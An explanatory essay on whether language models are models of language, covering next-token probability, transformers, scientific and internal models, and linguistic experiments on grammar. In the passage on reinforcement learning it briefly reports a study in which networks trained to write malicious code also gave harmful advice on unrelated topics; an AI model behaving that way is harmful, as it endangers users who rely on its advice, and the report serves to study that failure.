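# Is a language model a model of language, and can it build and use models internally?

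## What is a language model, and what does "model" mean?

A language model is a system that assigns probabilities to sequences of text. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models in this sense. Each is a large neural network, a program made of many simple numerical units whose behaviour comes from training on enormous collections of writing. It takes in text and returns a probability for every unit of text that might come next. Once trained, it can answer questions, translate, write computer programs and work through mathematical problems.

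Researchers disagree about how much such a network learns about language and the things language describes, partly because the word "model" has several meanings. A network can be a model of one thing and contain a model of another. It may or may not use the model it contains, and perhaps it can build new ones as it works. These are separate claims, and evidence that strongly supports one may do little to support another.

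### A probability for every string

Language models handle text in units called tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. GPT-3, for example, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all the finite strings that can be made from a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Each string gets a number between zero and one, and the numbers add up to one.

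There are infinitely many strings, so nobody can write the distribution out as a list. The chain rule of probability gets around this by splitting the probability of a string into a product, with one factor for each token given the tokens before it:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁) × p(end | w₁ … wₙ)

The last factor is the probability that the text stops there. This factorization is exact for any distribution over strings, so a rule for predicting the next token also fixes a probability for every whole text.

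Next-token probabilities don't always define a probability distribution over finite strings. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that most technical papers specify only the next-token probabilities and leave it implicit whether they define such a distribution. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives an example with two symbols, a and b, in which only another b can follow a b. Once the system produces a b, it never stops, so every finite string containing a b has probability zero, and the probabilities of all finite strings can add up to less than one. To define a distribution over finite strings, a model must give the end symbol enough probability that it eventually stops with probability one.

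Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) illustrates a bigram model with a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". A bigram model predicts each word from only the previous word, using probabilities calculated by counting. Two of the three sentences begin with "I", so the probability of "I" at the start is 2/3. "I" occurs three times and is followed by "am" twice, so the probability of "am" after "I" is also 2/3. The full calculation for "I am Sam" is as follows.

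| Previous word | Next word | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | I | 2/3 | 0.405 |
| I | am | 2/3 | 0.405 |
| am | Sam | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Sam | (end) | 1/2 | 0.693 |

The four probabilities multiply to 1/9. Even this tiny table gives nonzero probabilities to some word sequences that never occur as whole sentences in its corpus. "I am" gets 2/9, twice the probability of "I am Sam", and "I am Sam I am Sam" gets 1/54. "Am I Sam" gets zero because no sentence in the corpus starts with "am".

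### The training loss

To train a model, developers need a single number for how badly it predicts. They use the average negative log probability, also called the cross-entropy loss. At each position, take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, take the logarithm, change the sign, and average over all T positions:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

For "I am Sam", the last column of the table averages 0.549. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over the ten words of the corpus and the end marker would average ln 11, or about 2.40. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would average zero. Confident mistakes raise the loss a great deal, and giving probability zero to a token that then occurs makes it infinite.

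For a bigram model, counting gives the lowest possible loss on the training corpus. Counting fails for longer contexts because most long stretches of text occur once or never, even on the whole web. A neural network replaces the table of counts with a formula that has a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Training computes the loss at each position in the text and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

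This stage is called pre-training. Developers usually follow it with more next-token training on a smaller collection of instructions paired with good responses, so that the network answers a question when it might otherwise have continued with another one. Reinforcement learning then trains the network on whole responses. The network produces an answer, and the training process scores it using human preferences or an automatic check and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. This pushes the network towards text that people prefer or that passes the check, whereas pre-training only pushes it towards text like that in the corpus.

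### From a prompt to a prediction

Almost all current language models use a network design called the transformer. Its input is a prompt, the text that the user, and often the developer, supplies. A tokeniser cuts the prompt into tokens. The network then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, and adds information about the token's position to it.

These lists, or vectors, then pass through a stack of blocks, from 12 to 96 or more. Each block does two main things. The first is attention, which brings information from earlier positions into the current one. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". To update the vector for "it", the network needs information from both "chicken" and "road", since "it" could still refer to either.

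To do this, the network computes three new vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position i with the key at each position j up to and including i:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The network turns the scores into positive proportions that sum to one and uses them to take a weighted sum of the value vectors. Each block runs many of these calculations in parallel, each with its own weights, so they can capture different relations between words. GPT-3 runs 96 in each of its 96 layers, or 9,216 in total. After attention, a small feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing vector, so the vector at each position is a running total of the blocks' contributions so far.

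After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. In training, the loss at this position would be about 0.8 if the next word were "all" and about 2.5 if it were "that".

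To generate text, the program picks a token, usually at random according to the network's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the network again. It stops when it picks a special end token.

Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every user, prompt and step of generation. The activations are the vectors and scores that the network computes from the input, so they differ from one prompt to another. The input text also grows by one token at every step.

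A network's behaviour can therefore change a good deal while its weights stay the same. For example, a network will often do an unfamiliar task better after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt, an effect known as in-context learning. This change exists only in the text and the activations, so, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever the network learned from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

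This outline leaves open what the network computes between prompt and prediction. Training rewards good predictions regardless of how the network arrives at them. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a network trained to predict tokens only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason. They object that later training stages optimise for other things, and that a learning objective describes what shaped a system but falls far short of fully describing what the system does.

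### Three senses of "model"

In "language model", the word "model" has its statistical meaning. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, treats a language as a probability distribution over strings of words and a language model as a second distribution built to approximate the first. The closer the fit, the better the model. Relative entropy measures this fit and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

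Nobody knows the true distribution of English, so this can't be computed directly. Developers instead measure cross-entropy on a large sample of text. The two quantities differ by the entropy of the language itself, which does not depend on the model, so lowering one lowers the other. People disagree about what the true distribution is a distribution of. The term "language model" goes back to IBM's work on speech recognition in the 1970s, and the idea goes back to Claude Shannon in 1948 and Andrei Markov in 1913. By this standard, the three-sentence bigram table is also a very bad language model.

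Scientists and engineers often mean something different by "model". A scientific model is an object that people use to stand for a target, the thing they want to predict, explain or explore. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik mentions the scale model that helped engineers design the liner Queen Mary, and Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. The predictor looks nothing like the sea. It works because it combines oscillations of different frequencies into one that rises and falls as the tide does at a given place. Craik says a model has "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates.

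The match holds only in the respects under consideration, and Craik adds that any working model must break down somewhere, because it is a different thing from its target. People use such a device by translating the outside process into the machine's settings, letting the machine run, and translating the result back into a claim about the world. So whether an object is a scientific model depends partly on how people use it. Linguists might use a trained language model this way, and Millière's chapter examines whether it can help them study how humans acquire and know a language.

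Craik used these machines to support a proposal about brains. He suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of its own possible actions. It could then try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. The same three steps occur, but the organism does the translating itself. The senses turn events into neural patterns, the patterns interact, and the muscles turn the outcome back into events.

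AI researchers usually call this kind of internal model a "world model". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says the term has so many uses that it obscures as much as it clarifies. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a world model in reinforcement learning as a learned model of an environment's dynamics that allows planning, which is close to what Craik had in mind.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a much weaker definition, which requires only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way. The network doesn't need to simulate the results of actions, so it could qualify by tracking where every piece stands on a board without ever trying out a move. The term "internal model" is best kept broad enough to cover both definitions, so here it means a structure inside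 a network that corresponds to the state or the workings of something outside it. How close the correspondence has to be needs a more formal answer.

### Being, containing, using and building

Kelvin's machine is a model of the tide. A ship carrying the machine contains a model of the tide, even if nobody looks at it. If the captain consults it to decide when to sail, the crew are using the model. If they take tide readings at an unfamiliar harbour for a few weeks and work out a new arrangement of pulleys to fit them, they have built a model of the tide there.

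A language model is a statistical model of text because its loss trains it to be one. Accurate output does not settle whether it also contains an internal model of anything, because that depends on how it works inside. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict the next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They see little point in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

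Researchers may be able to read a fact off a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. To find out whether it does, they have to change the activations and see whether the network's answer changes.

A language model could build an internal model in its weights during training. This takes a lot of time and computing power, but the result is available for every later prompt. It could also build one in its activations while reading a prompt. Given the rules of a game that appears nowhere in its training data, it might form a representation of that game, which would be gone once the conversation was over.

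A language model can also build a model in the text it writes. Developers now train many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and each token of that reasoning becomes input for every later step. Craik noticed that people with a piece of paper can do long calculations that they could never do in their heads. A language model can likewise write out a table of positions, a set of equations or a short program, and then consult it. Such a model lasts as long as the text does and anyone can inspect it, although the network might still answer without relying on it.

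## What is a trained language model a model of?

Training makes a network a statistical model of text. The network might also serve as a scientific model, but people disagree about what it would be a model of. One candidate is the training text itself. Another is a public language such as English, shared by a community of speakers. A more abstract candidate is the pattern of what people could say in a language and how likely they are to say it. A network could fit one of these closely and another badly, so it means little to say that it "models language" without saying which one.

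### The training text

Veres (2021), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposes replacing the term "language model" with "corpus model", a corpus being a collection of texts. He argues that the success of neural networks doesn't show that human language can do without grammatical rules, as some researchers think. The same networks write working programs in languages such as Python, which people designed to have grammars, so the same reasoning would imply that Python has no grammar. John Backus at IBM even took the idea for the notation that defines the syntax of programming languages from Noam Chomsky's rewrite rules, which replace "sentence" with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and so on down to the words.

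This is a good argument against inferring a theory of grammar from a network's performance, but it doesn't show that the corpus is the only thing the network models. Someone could accept the argument and still think that a network trained on Python programs is a model of Python.

Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, objects to the new name because of how developers train networks. A perfect model of a corpus would take the opening words and reproduce the rest exactly. Developers regard this as a fault, called overfitting. To avoid it, they check the loss on held-out text during training and use techniques such as weight decay, which discourages very large weights. They want the network to predict text it has not seen. Grindrod imagines an "ultimate corpus" of every text people could produce in a language, and treats the training text as a small sample of it.

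A sample of text shows what a language is like only if it is representative. Held-out text usually comes from the same collection as the training text, so a low loss on it shows that the network has learned about the source of that collection, which might be a few years of English web pages. Showing that it has learned about English takes a further test. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, accept that a network inherits the biases of its corpus, but say that it also models language use at large to the extent that it predicts text from elsewhere. This seems right, and anyone with a collection of private letters or transcribed conversations can measure how well a network predicts them.

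Another objection applies even to a model that fits the data perfectly. Ladyman and Nefdt quote van Rooij, who wrote in 2022 that such a model can be "a convenient summary of data" but fails to explain why the data has the pattern it does. The bigram table built from three sentences is a clear example, since it records how often "am" follows "I" but contains nothing about English verbs agreeing with their subjects. A neural network might contain something closer to an explanation, but its predictions alone won't show whether it does.

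### A public language

Chomsky distinguishes a speaker's internal language system, the I-language, from an external language that a community shares, the E-language. He thinks linguists should study the internal system. He argues that external languages explain nothing and have arbitrary borders. For example, some German dialects are very close to Dutch ones, but their speakers can't understand speakers of some other German dialects. Grindrod replies that an economist who studies wages in the North of England also has to draw a somewhat arbitrary border, but the study can still be scientific.

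Grindrod then argues that a trained network is well placed to model an external language. Such a language consists, at least largely, of conventions about grammar, meaning and so on. A group has a convention only if its members' usage reflects it. A training corpus records the usage of an enormous group, so a network that predicts the corpus well will pick up the group's conventions.

The network will also learn a lot that isn't about language. A good network predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is", and that prediction depends mostly on a fact about France. A linguist who wants to use the network as a model of English therefore needs a way to specify which parts of it are meant to represent English. Grindrod takes one from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, who holds that a scientific model consists of a structure and a *construal*, the modeller's interpretation of the structure.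 Weisberg's example is the Lotka–Volterra equations, which first served as a model of predator and prey populations in the Adriatic after the First World War. An economist later gave the same equations a different construal, using them to model employment and the workers' share of national income.

A construal has four parts. The table gives two ways of filling them in for a language model.

| Part | What it settles | Minimal construal | Ambitious construal |
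|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Which parts of the model stand for which parts of the target | Inputs and outputs stand for the production of text | Internal features also stand for conventions |
| Scope | Which aspects of the target the model covers | The text that people produce | The text and the conventions that regulate it |
| Dynamical fidelity | How close the model's output must come to the target's | Some standard of predictive accuracy | Some standard of predictive accuracy |
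| Representational fidelity | How closely the way the model produces its output must match the target's way | No requirement | Some match in internal structure |

Grindrod wants the ambitious version, because the minimal one only predicts what people will write, which hardly any linguist is trying to do. The difficulty is that developers choose a network's architecture, data and loss but don't design its internal features, which emerge from training. The construal therefore has to come from experiments after training. In 2020, for example, Manning and colleagues used a simple linear transformation to recover the grammatical relations between the words of a sentence from a network's activations. Grindrod presents this as a first step towards an assignment for syntax.

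Finding a feature that researchers can read is only a first step. Representational fidelity concerns how the model produces its output, so the feature is relevant only if it plays a part in that output, and researchers would have to intervene on it to find out. It also isn't obvious what internal structure a single network should share with the millions of speakers who produce sentences using a language's conventions, since each has a different brain and a slightly different vocabulary. The minimal construal already applies to any network that predicts well, while the ambitious one is still mostly a research programme.

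### What is possible and what is likely

Ladyman and Nefdt propose a target that doesn't require settling what a language is. They say science describes *modal structure*, meaning what can happen, what must happen and what would probably happen under given conditions. This includes causes, mechanisms and laws, as well as statistical patterns that carry over to new cases. A model can therefore capture some modal structure but not all of it.

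In Kepler's model of the solar system, the planets move around the Sun. Because the orbits of Venus and Mercury lie inside the Earth's, both planets must show a full set of phases, as the Moon does. The model correctly predicts these phases, and not by accident, but it describes only motions, not forces. Newton added the force of gravity but could not explain how it travels through space, which general relativity later did. Kepler's laws are still a good approximation.

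Ladyman and Nefdt cite Hasok Chang's finding that people could measure temperature precisely and reliably decades before they had a successful theory of what they were measuring. Some of the theories involved turned out to be false. By analogy, a network could track real features of a language before linguists agree on what a language is, even if it doesn't work the way a human speaker does.

As evidence, Ladyman and Nefdt point to signs that networks are sensitive to the nested structure of sentences, to how the meanings of parts make up the meaning of a whole, and to what speakers imply without stating. Lake and Baroni (2018) tested the second with artificial commands such as "jump twice", which a network had to turn into JUMP JUMP, and checked whether it could handle new combinations of familiar parts. Early networks had mixed results, and transformers have since done much better. Such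 tests are the right ones for a claim about modal structure because they cover cases outside the data. Ladyman and Nefdt place language models "somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system".

But capturing some modal structure is easy. By their account, even Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy captured some, and presumably the bigram table does too. Yet that table allows some strings that aren't English sentences and rules out some that are. To make a useful claim about a network, we have to say which possibilities it gets right.

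A neural language model gives every string of tokens some probability, because the softmax function never returns exactly zero. A string may have a low probability because it is ungrammatical, because it is false or because nobody would bother to write it. "The capital of France is Lyon", for example, is grammatical but false. Anyone using the network to learn what English permits has to separate these causes, for instance by comparing sentences that differ only in grammar.

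### Prediction and explanation

Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, conclude that language models "hardly offer any explanations for language". They follow van Rooij in holding that a scientific model has an object it represents, a medium that represents it, a meaning and a user. The user has to translate what they learn about the model into knowledge of the object. They argue that this translation fails for language models because companies keep the training data secret and because the output contains errors that no human speaker would make.

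Their examples of such errors come from ChatGPT in early 2023 and are weak evidence about the networks of late 2026. The complaint about secrecy applies to commercial products, and a linguist can avoid it by training a network on a known corpus. Their point about explanation is stronger, because a researcher who finds that a network handles some construction badly when its words are rare still has to explain that finding. They say they would change their minds if a network predicted that people will find one type of sentence harder to parse than another, no existing theory gave a reason to expect this, and experiments then confirmed it. In 2023 they knew of no such case.

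Resnik is more optimistic. He grants that a network could approximate human text without sharing the hidden process that produces it, but thinks it would be shocking if networks this accurate had captured no important aspects of that process. This is a reason to look for such aspects, but not evidence for any particular one.

Part of this dispute comes from conflating two kinds of explanation. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) distinguishes how-possibly explanations, which show how something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which identify the mechanism that actually produces it. Millière had already suggested that suitably designed language models could provide how-possibly explanations of language learning.

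Their main example of the how-possibly kind is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two types of piece on a grid and moved any piece that had too few neighbours of its own type, for example fewer than a third. Segregated neighbourhoods formed even with a preference this mild. He didn't try to match the grid to a real city, so the model doesn't show why any particular city is segregated, but it undermines the belief that segregation requires strong prejudice.

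A language model can do the same to claims about what language learning requires. Many linguists have argued that children could not learn complex grammar from what they hear without strong innate biases specific to language. A network that learned the grammar without those biases would be a counterexample, even if it worked nothing like a child. However, Suzuki and Sugawara require that the scenario be credible to people who know the field, and the quantity of text affects how credible it is. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, and networks typically train on thousands of times more. Researchers have trained networks on 100 million words or fewer with good results on grammar, but many of the best ones went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times.

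Suzuki and Sugawara set two conditions for how-actually explanations. The network must take the same type of input as people and broadly predict their behaviour. Its internal workings must also map onto the brain's through the same kinds of transformation that scientists use to match one individual's brain to another's. They think an image-recognition network has met both conditions. It makes errors like those of people and monkeys, and its lower, middle and upper layers match successive stages of the visual system.

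Language models meet neither condition yet. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that the probabilities from language models underestimate how much people struggle with sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which readers tend to misread at first. Neuroscientists don't even agree on the boundaries of the brain's classic language areas, so there is no settled sequence of stages to compare with a network's layers.

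Suzuki and Sugawara describe how-possibly and how-actually explanation as the ends of a continuum. This helps counter the view that networks are either complete theories or worthless, but it could mislead. Better grammar alone doesn't bring a network closer to explaining how people actually learn, which takes evidence from comparisons with people.

### One network, many languages

Grindrod assumes that everything in the corpus belongs to the same public language, but many networks train on text in dozens of languages, which raises the question of what those networks model.

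As a model of its corpus it presents no difficulty. If each text is in one language, the distribution that the network is trained to match is a weighted sum:

p(text) = Σ share(L) × p(text | L)

Here share(L) is the proportion of texts in language L. The sum does not describe a language that anyone speaks. The shares reflect how much text the developers collected in each language, which may have little to do with how many people speak it.

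The prompt affects which language the network predicts. Suppose that 90% of the texts are English and 10% French, and that "chat" is the first word of one in 100,000 English texts and one in 10,000 French texts. After that single word, the probability that the text is French is (0.1 × 0.0001) / (0.1 × 0.0001 + 0.9 × 0.00001), or about 53%. If the next word is "noir", French becomes nearly certain, and a good network will put almost all its probability on French continuations. A linguist can therefore use the network's predictions after French prompts as a model of French and its predictions after English prompts as a model of English, much as different scientists used the same equations for fish and for wages.

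This works for the minimal construal. For the ambitious one, the linguist would have to find out which internal features belong to French, which to English and which to both. If the network's French relied partly on English patterns, it would be a worse model of French than its fluency suggests. But real languages aren't fully separate either. Grindrod mentions Ruth Millikan's view that public language is a mass of overlapping conventions that cluster in communities, and a multilingual network is a more natural model of that than of any single language with a sharp border.

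### A distribution changed by reinforcement learning

Resnik stresses that reinforcement learning from human preferences turns one language model into another, similar one, because the training objective usually includes a penalty for straying too far from the original. In the most common version, the ideal outcome for a given prompt has a simple formula:

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(score / β)

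The score measures how much people like the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose only three responses are possible and β is 0.5.

| Response | Original probability | Score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rude reply | 0.80 | 0 | 0.35 |
| "Sorry, I can't find it" | 0.15 | 1 | 0.49 |
| "Sorry, I cannot find it" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.16 |

The new network is a bad model of how often people are rude, but "can't" is still three times as likely as "cannot", because the two polite replies have the same score. In the ideal case, the network keeps whatever it had learned about choices that don't affect the score, and every response that was possible before remains possible, because the formula multiplies each probability by a positive number.

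Resnik points out that, in practice, developers don't clearly understand how such methods alter a network's internal structure. He cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained networks further to write malicious code and found that they also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. A linguist therefore can't assume that training meant to change a network's conversational manner has left its grammar unchanged, and would do better to compare the network with the version from before that training.

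Ladyman and Nefdt reply to Veres that human feedback in this later training also shapes the network, so the corpus is not its only resource. That is true, but the feedback doesn't bring the network any closer to English, because it trains the network partly to produce text that raters reward, which no community writes by convention. Grindrod avoids the problem by considering only networks without commercial tuning. That seems right for most linguistic purposes, so the network in a popular chatbot is often the wrong one to study.

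### Whether a model needs a user

Ladyman and Nefdt report philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that a model represents something only given an agent with a purpose. This is hard to deny for scientific models. The Lotka–Volterra equations can describe fish or wages, and nothing in the equations determines which. Similarly, we can compute a network's loss on English novels, French newspapers or Python programs, and nothing in the network determines which loss measures its success. A network that only answers customers' questions isn't yet a scientific model of English, even if it would make a good one. It becomes one when somebody uses it to study English and says what in the network stands for what in English.

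Internal models, by contrast, don't depend on a researcher's purposes. Ladyman and Nefdt mention a network trained on moves in the board game Othello that appears to represent the state of the board. If it does, it did so before any researcher looked. Researchers can also be right or wrong about whether the representation affects the network's next move, whatever their purposes. Craik's small-scale model in the head needs no outside user either.

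A definition of an internal model can leave out the user only if it limits what counts as a match between the network's activations and their target. Given enough freedom in choosing the mapping, a researcher could match almost any complicated set of activations to almost any target, and the match would then depend more on the researcher's ingenuity than on the network.

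## Can one trained network serve as a model of human grammar?

A trained network might also serve as a model of the internal language system that Chomsky wants linguists to study. He calls what a speaker knows about a language competence, and what the speaker says, writes and understands performance. Memory, attention and slips of the tongue also affect performance. For example, English grammar lets a speaker put one clause inside another and a third inside that, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". Most people can't follow this sentence, which Chomsky attributes to the limits of their memory rather than to their grammar.

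A language model trains on text, so all its evidence comes from performance. Millière says that any network that behaves enough like people across a wide range of tasks counts as a model of performance, though some are better models than others. The best predictors of text aren't always the best models of people. Large networks make fewer grammatical mistakes than people, and Shain and colleagues found in 2022 that the smallest GPT-2 predicted how long people take to read each word better than the much larger GPT-3 did.

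### Competence plus noise

Dupre (2021), in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?*, argues that competence and performance can differ arbitrarily, and calls it unmotivated to assume that performance is just competence with random errors added. If that assumption were true, a network could recover the grammar by averaging. For example, people sometimes write "the keys is", but they write "the keys are" far more often, so averaging over a large enough corpus would remove the mistake.

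More text might not help with the sentence about the rat. People almost never write such sentences, so a perfect model of what they write would give them tiny probabilities however large the corpus. It would also give ungrammatical strings tiny probabilities, so nobody could tell from the probability alone whether grammar or memory made a string improbable.

As Millière points out, Dupre's conclusion depends on there being a wide gap between competence and performance. Generative linguists, who follow Chomsky in describing a grammar as a system of rules that generates sentences, mostly believe the gap is wide. If they are right, we shouldn't expect training on text to produce human competence, though Dupre allows that it could. Many other linguists think the gap is narrower. The case for a wide gap also rests partly on the claim that nobody could learn a grammar just from hearing sentences,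 and successful networks weaken that claim.

Linguists can't observe competence directly either. They mostly infer it from speakers' judgments about which sentences sound acceptable, and word frequency, plausibility and memory affect those judgments too. Linguists deal with this by comparing carefully chosen sentences, and they can do the same with a network. So Dupre gives a good reason not to infer a human grammar from a low training loss, but the experiments are still worth doing.

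### Networks as "model systems"

Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* that language models can serve as "model systems", roughly as laboratory mice do in medicine, but don't replace linguistic theory.

In 2023, Steven Piantadosi made the stronger claim that these networks refute nearly everything generative linguists have firmly asserted about inborn knowledge of language. Futrell and Mahowald think it is short-sighted to throw out the older theories for this reason. Researchers need concepts such as agreement and embedded clauses even to test a network. Every learner also needs an inductive bias, a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. They think networks greatly widen the range of biases that could be enough to learn a language, but don't show that children lack such biases.

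They expect parallels between networks and people partly because networks trained to recognise objects developed edge detectors like those in the brain. They explain this with Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle, according to which harder problems have fewer solutions. There are scores of ways to sort a list of numbers, but perhaps only a few good ways to see or to learn a language. If so, brains and networks should end up with similar solutions.

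Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, rejects the term "model systems" by going through the three levels of explanation that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why. For the Fibonacci numbers, the definition that each number is the sum of the two before it belongs to this level. The algorithmic level covers the steps. One program might work up from the start of the sequence, while another works down from the requested number by calling itself. The implementation level covers the physical device that carries out the steps.

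Resnik spends little time on the implementation level, since recent findings about the brain have had little influence on modern networks and Futrell and Mahowald don't claim otherwise. At the algorithmic level, he doubts that networks and people converge, since sharks and dolphins both have to catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He also thinks that language, unlike object recognition, breaks down into very distinct subproblems. Medical researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferret lungs work like ours, but nobody has comparable knowledge about networks. At the computational level, he says that even if a network matches what people compute, someone still has to connect it to a biologically plausible account of how people process language in real time.

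Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal if they were given sharks whose brains were easy to examine. This is a good answer to the charge that networks are irrelevant, but it gives up some of the stronger claim that a network can serve as a model of human grammar. The sharks would show what else can catch prey, and the scientists would still have to study dolphins to find out how dolphins do it. Until someone establishes that a network and a person use the same steps, the network offers only a how-possibly explanation.

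Resnik is happy to use networks as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) agree that this is useful but say that such estimates don't reveal the mental steps of reading. They also cite experiments in which the estimates don't match how people respond to sentences that swap who did what to whom.

### Strings and structures

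In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call language models "useless for linguistics" because the models are probabilistic models of word strings, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures. They add that children need far less input and that language models can't distinguish possible human languages from impossible ones.

Futrell and Mahowald call the first of these arguments the "String Statistics Strawman". Chomsky showed in 1957 that simple statistical models, which predict each word from the few before it, can't capture grammar. Language models are also statistical and learn from strings, but that doesn't mean they have the same limits, just as children who learn from sound can represent more than sound.

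A hierarchical grammar, which builds phrases inside phrases, can also assign probabilities to strings, as a language model does. Suppose every sentence is a noun phrase followed by "bark". A noun phrase is "dogs" with probability 0.7, or two smaller noun phrases joined by "near" with probability 0.3. "Dogs near dogs bark" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.147.

This shows only that a network could represent hierarchical structure. That is enough to refute the argument that no language model could have a grammar, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular model has one.

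### Pairs of sentences

Researchers test whether a network has learned grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to sentences that differ as little as possible. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a network that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Comparing unrelated sentences would be a bad test because probability also depends on how common the words are. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹. It gives the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is about 64 times lower, because the words are rarer.

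Futrell and Mahowald report that, on sentences of this kind, GPT-2 always gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one when the subject was plural, and did so in 79% of cases when it was singular. People score 85% on this task.

A second comparison kept the verb the same and changed the subject. A singular subject raised the probability of "is" in every case, and a plural subject raised the probability of "are" in 95% of cases. So even when GPT-2 wrongly preferred "are" after a singular subject, the subject had still made "is" more likely, but something else, perhaps a nearby plural noun, had outweighed its effect.

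This looks a lot like the gap between competence and performance in people. Millière warns against the double standard of excusing human errors as slips but treating a network's errors as proof that it doesn't know the rule. If people can know the agreement rule and still get 15% of these sentences wrong, GPT-2's score of 79% doesn't show that it lacks the rule.

A high score doesn't show that a network has learned the rule, either. A simple model that counts short sequences of words does fairly well on parts of BLiMP, a large collection of such pairs. A better test would use sentences for which a shortcut and the real rule give different answers, and would keep such sentences out of the training data. Most of the existing tests are also in English.

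### Learning a rule from ambiguous examples

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, ran tests of this kind. In one task, a network has to turn a statement such as "My walrus does move" into the question "Does my walrus move?" It could learn a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, or a hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. Both rules work for "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", but the linear rule fails on "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", giving "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

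The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 100,000 examples. Half were statements paired with questions, and both rules fitted all of them. The other half only required copying and included statements like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing. The training data therefore contained this type of sentence, but never paired with its question.

The team compared five training objectives on up to five tasks, including a German version and a task on verb agreement. Nearly all the networks scored close to 100% on familiar sentence types. Only ordinary language modelling, which predicts every token of both the statement and the question, did well on the new types in all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions. Objectives that scored only the answer usually did much worse. This helps explain why earlier studies that used such objectives found that networks learn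 the linear rule.

Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language modelling favours the hierarchical rule because a hierarchical grammar is a simpler account of whole sentences. They scored grammars with Bayes' rule:

P(grammar | data) ∝ P(grammar) × P(data | grammar)

A grammar's score has two factors, one that is higher for simpler grammars and one that is higher for grammars that fit the data better. The transformers tended to generalise hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar had the higher score, but not in a case where a linear grammar scored higher. This is a correlation over a few artificial datasets, but it explains how a network could prefer hierarchical rules without having them built in.

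The team also took a partly trained network that got only 30% of the new questions right and removed some of its attention heads, the parallel attention calculations in each block, leaving everything else unchanged. The network got 100% right with one set of heads removed and 0% with another, though in the second case it still handled the familiar sentences perfectly. The same procedure found neither rule in networks with random weights. When the team added 10,000 training examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the linear rule.

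Millière suggests that competing circuits like these may be the closest thing a network has to the human gap between competence and performance. On this reading, the network that scored 30% already had the right competence. But it also contained an equally complete circuit for the wrong rule, and a linguist would need a reason to call one its competence and the other interference. The team used 100 of the new questions to decide which heads to keep for the hierarchical rule, so they already knew which rule they were looking for.

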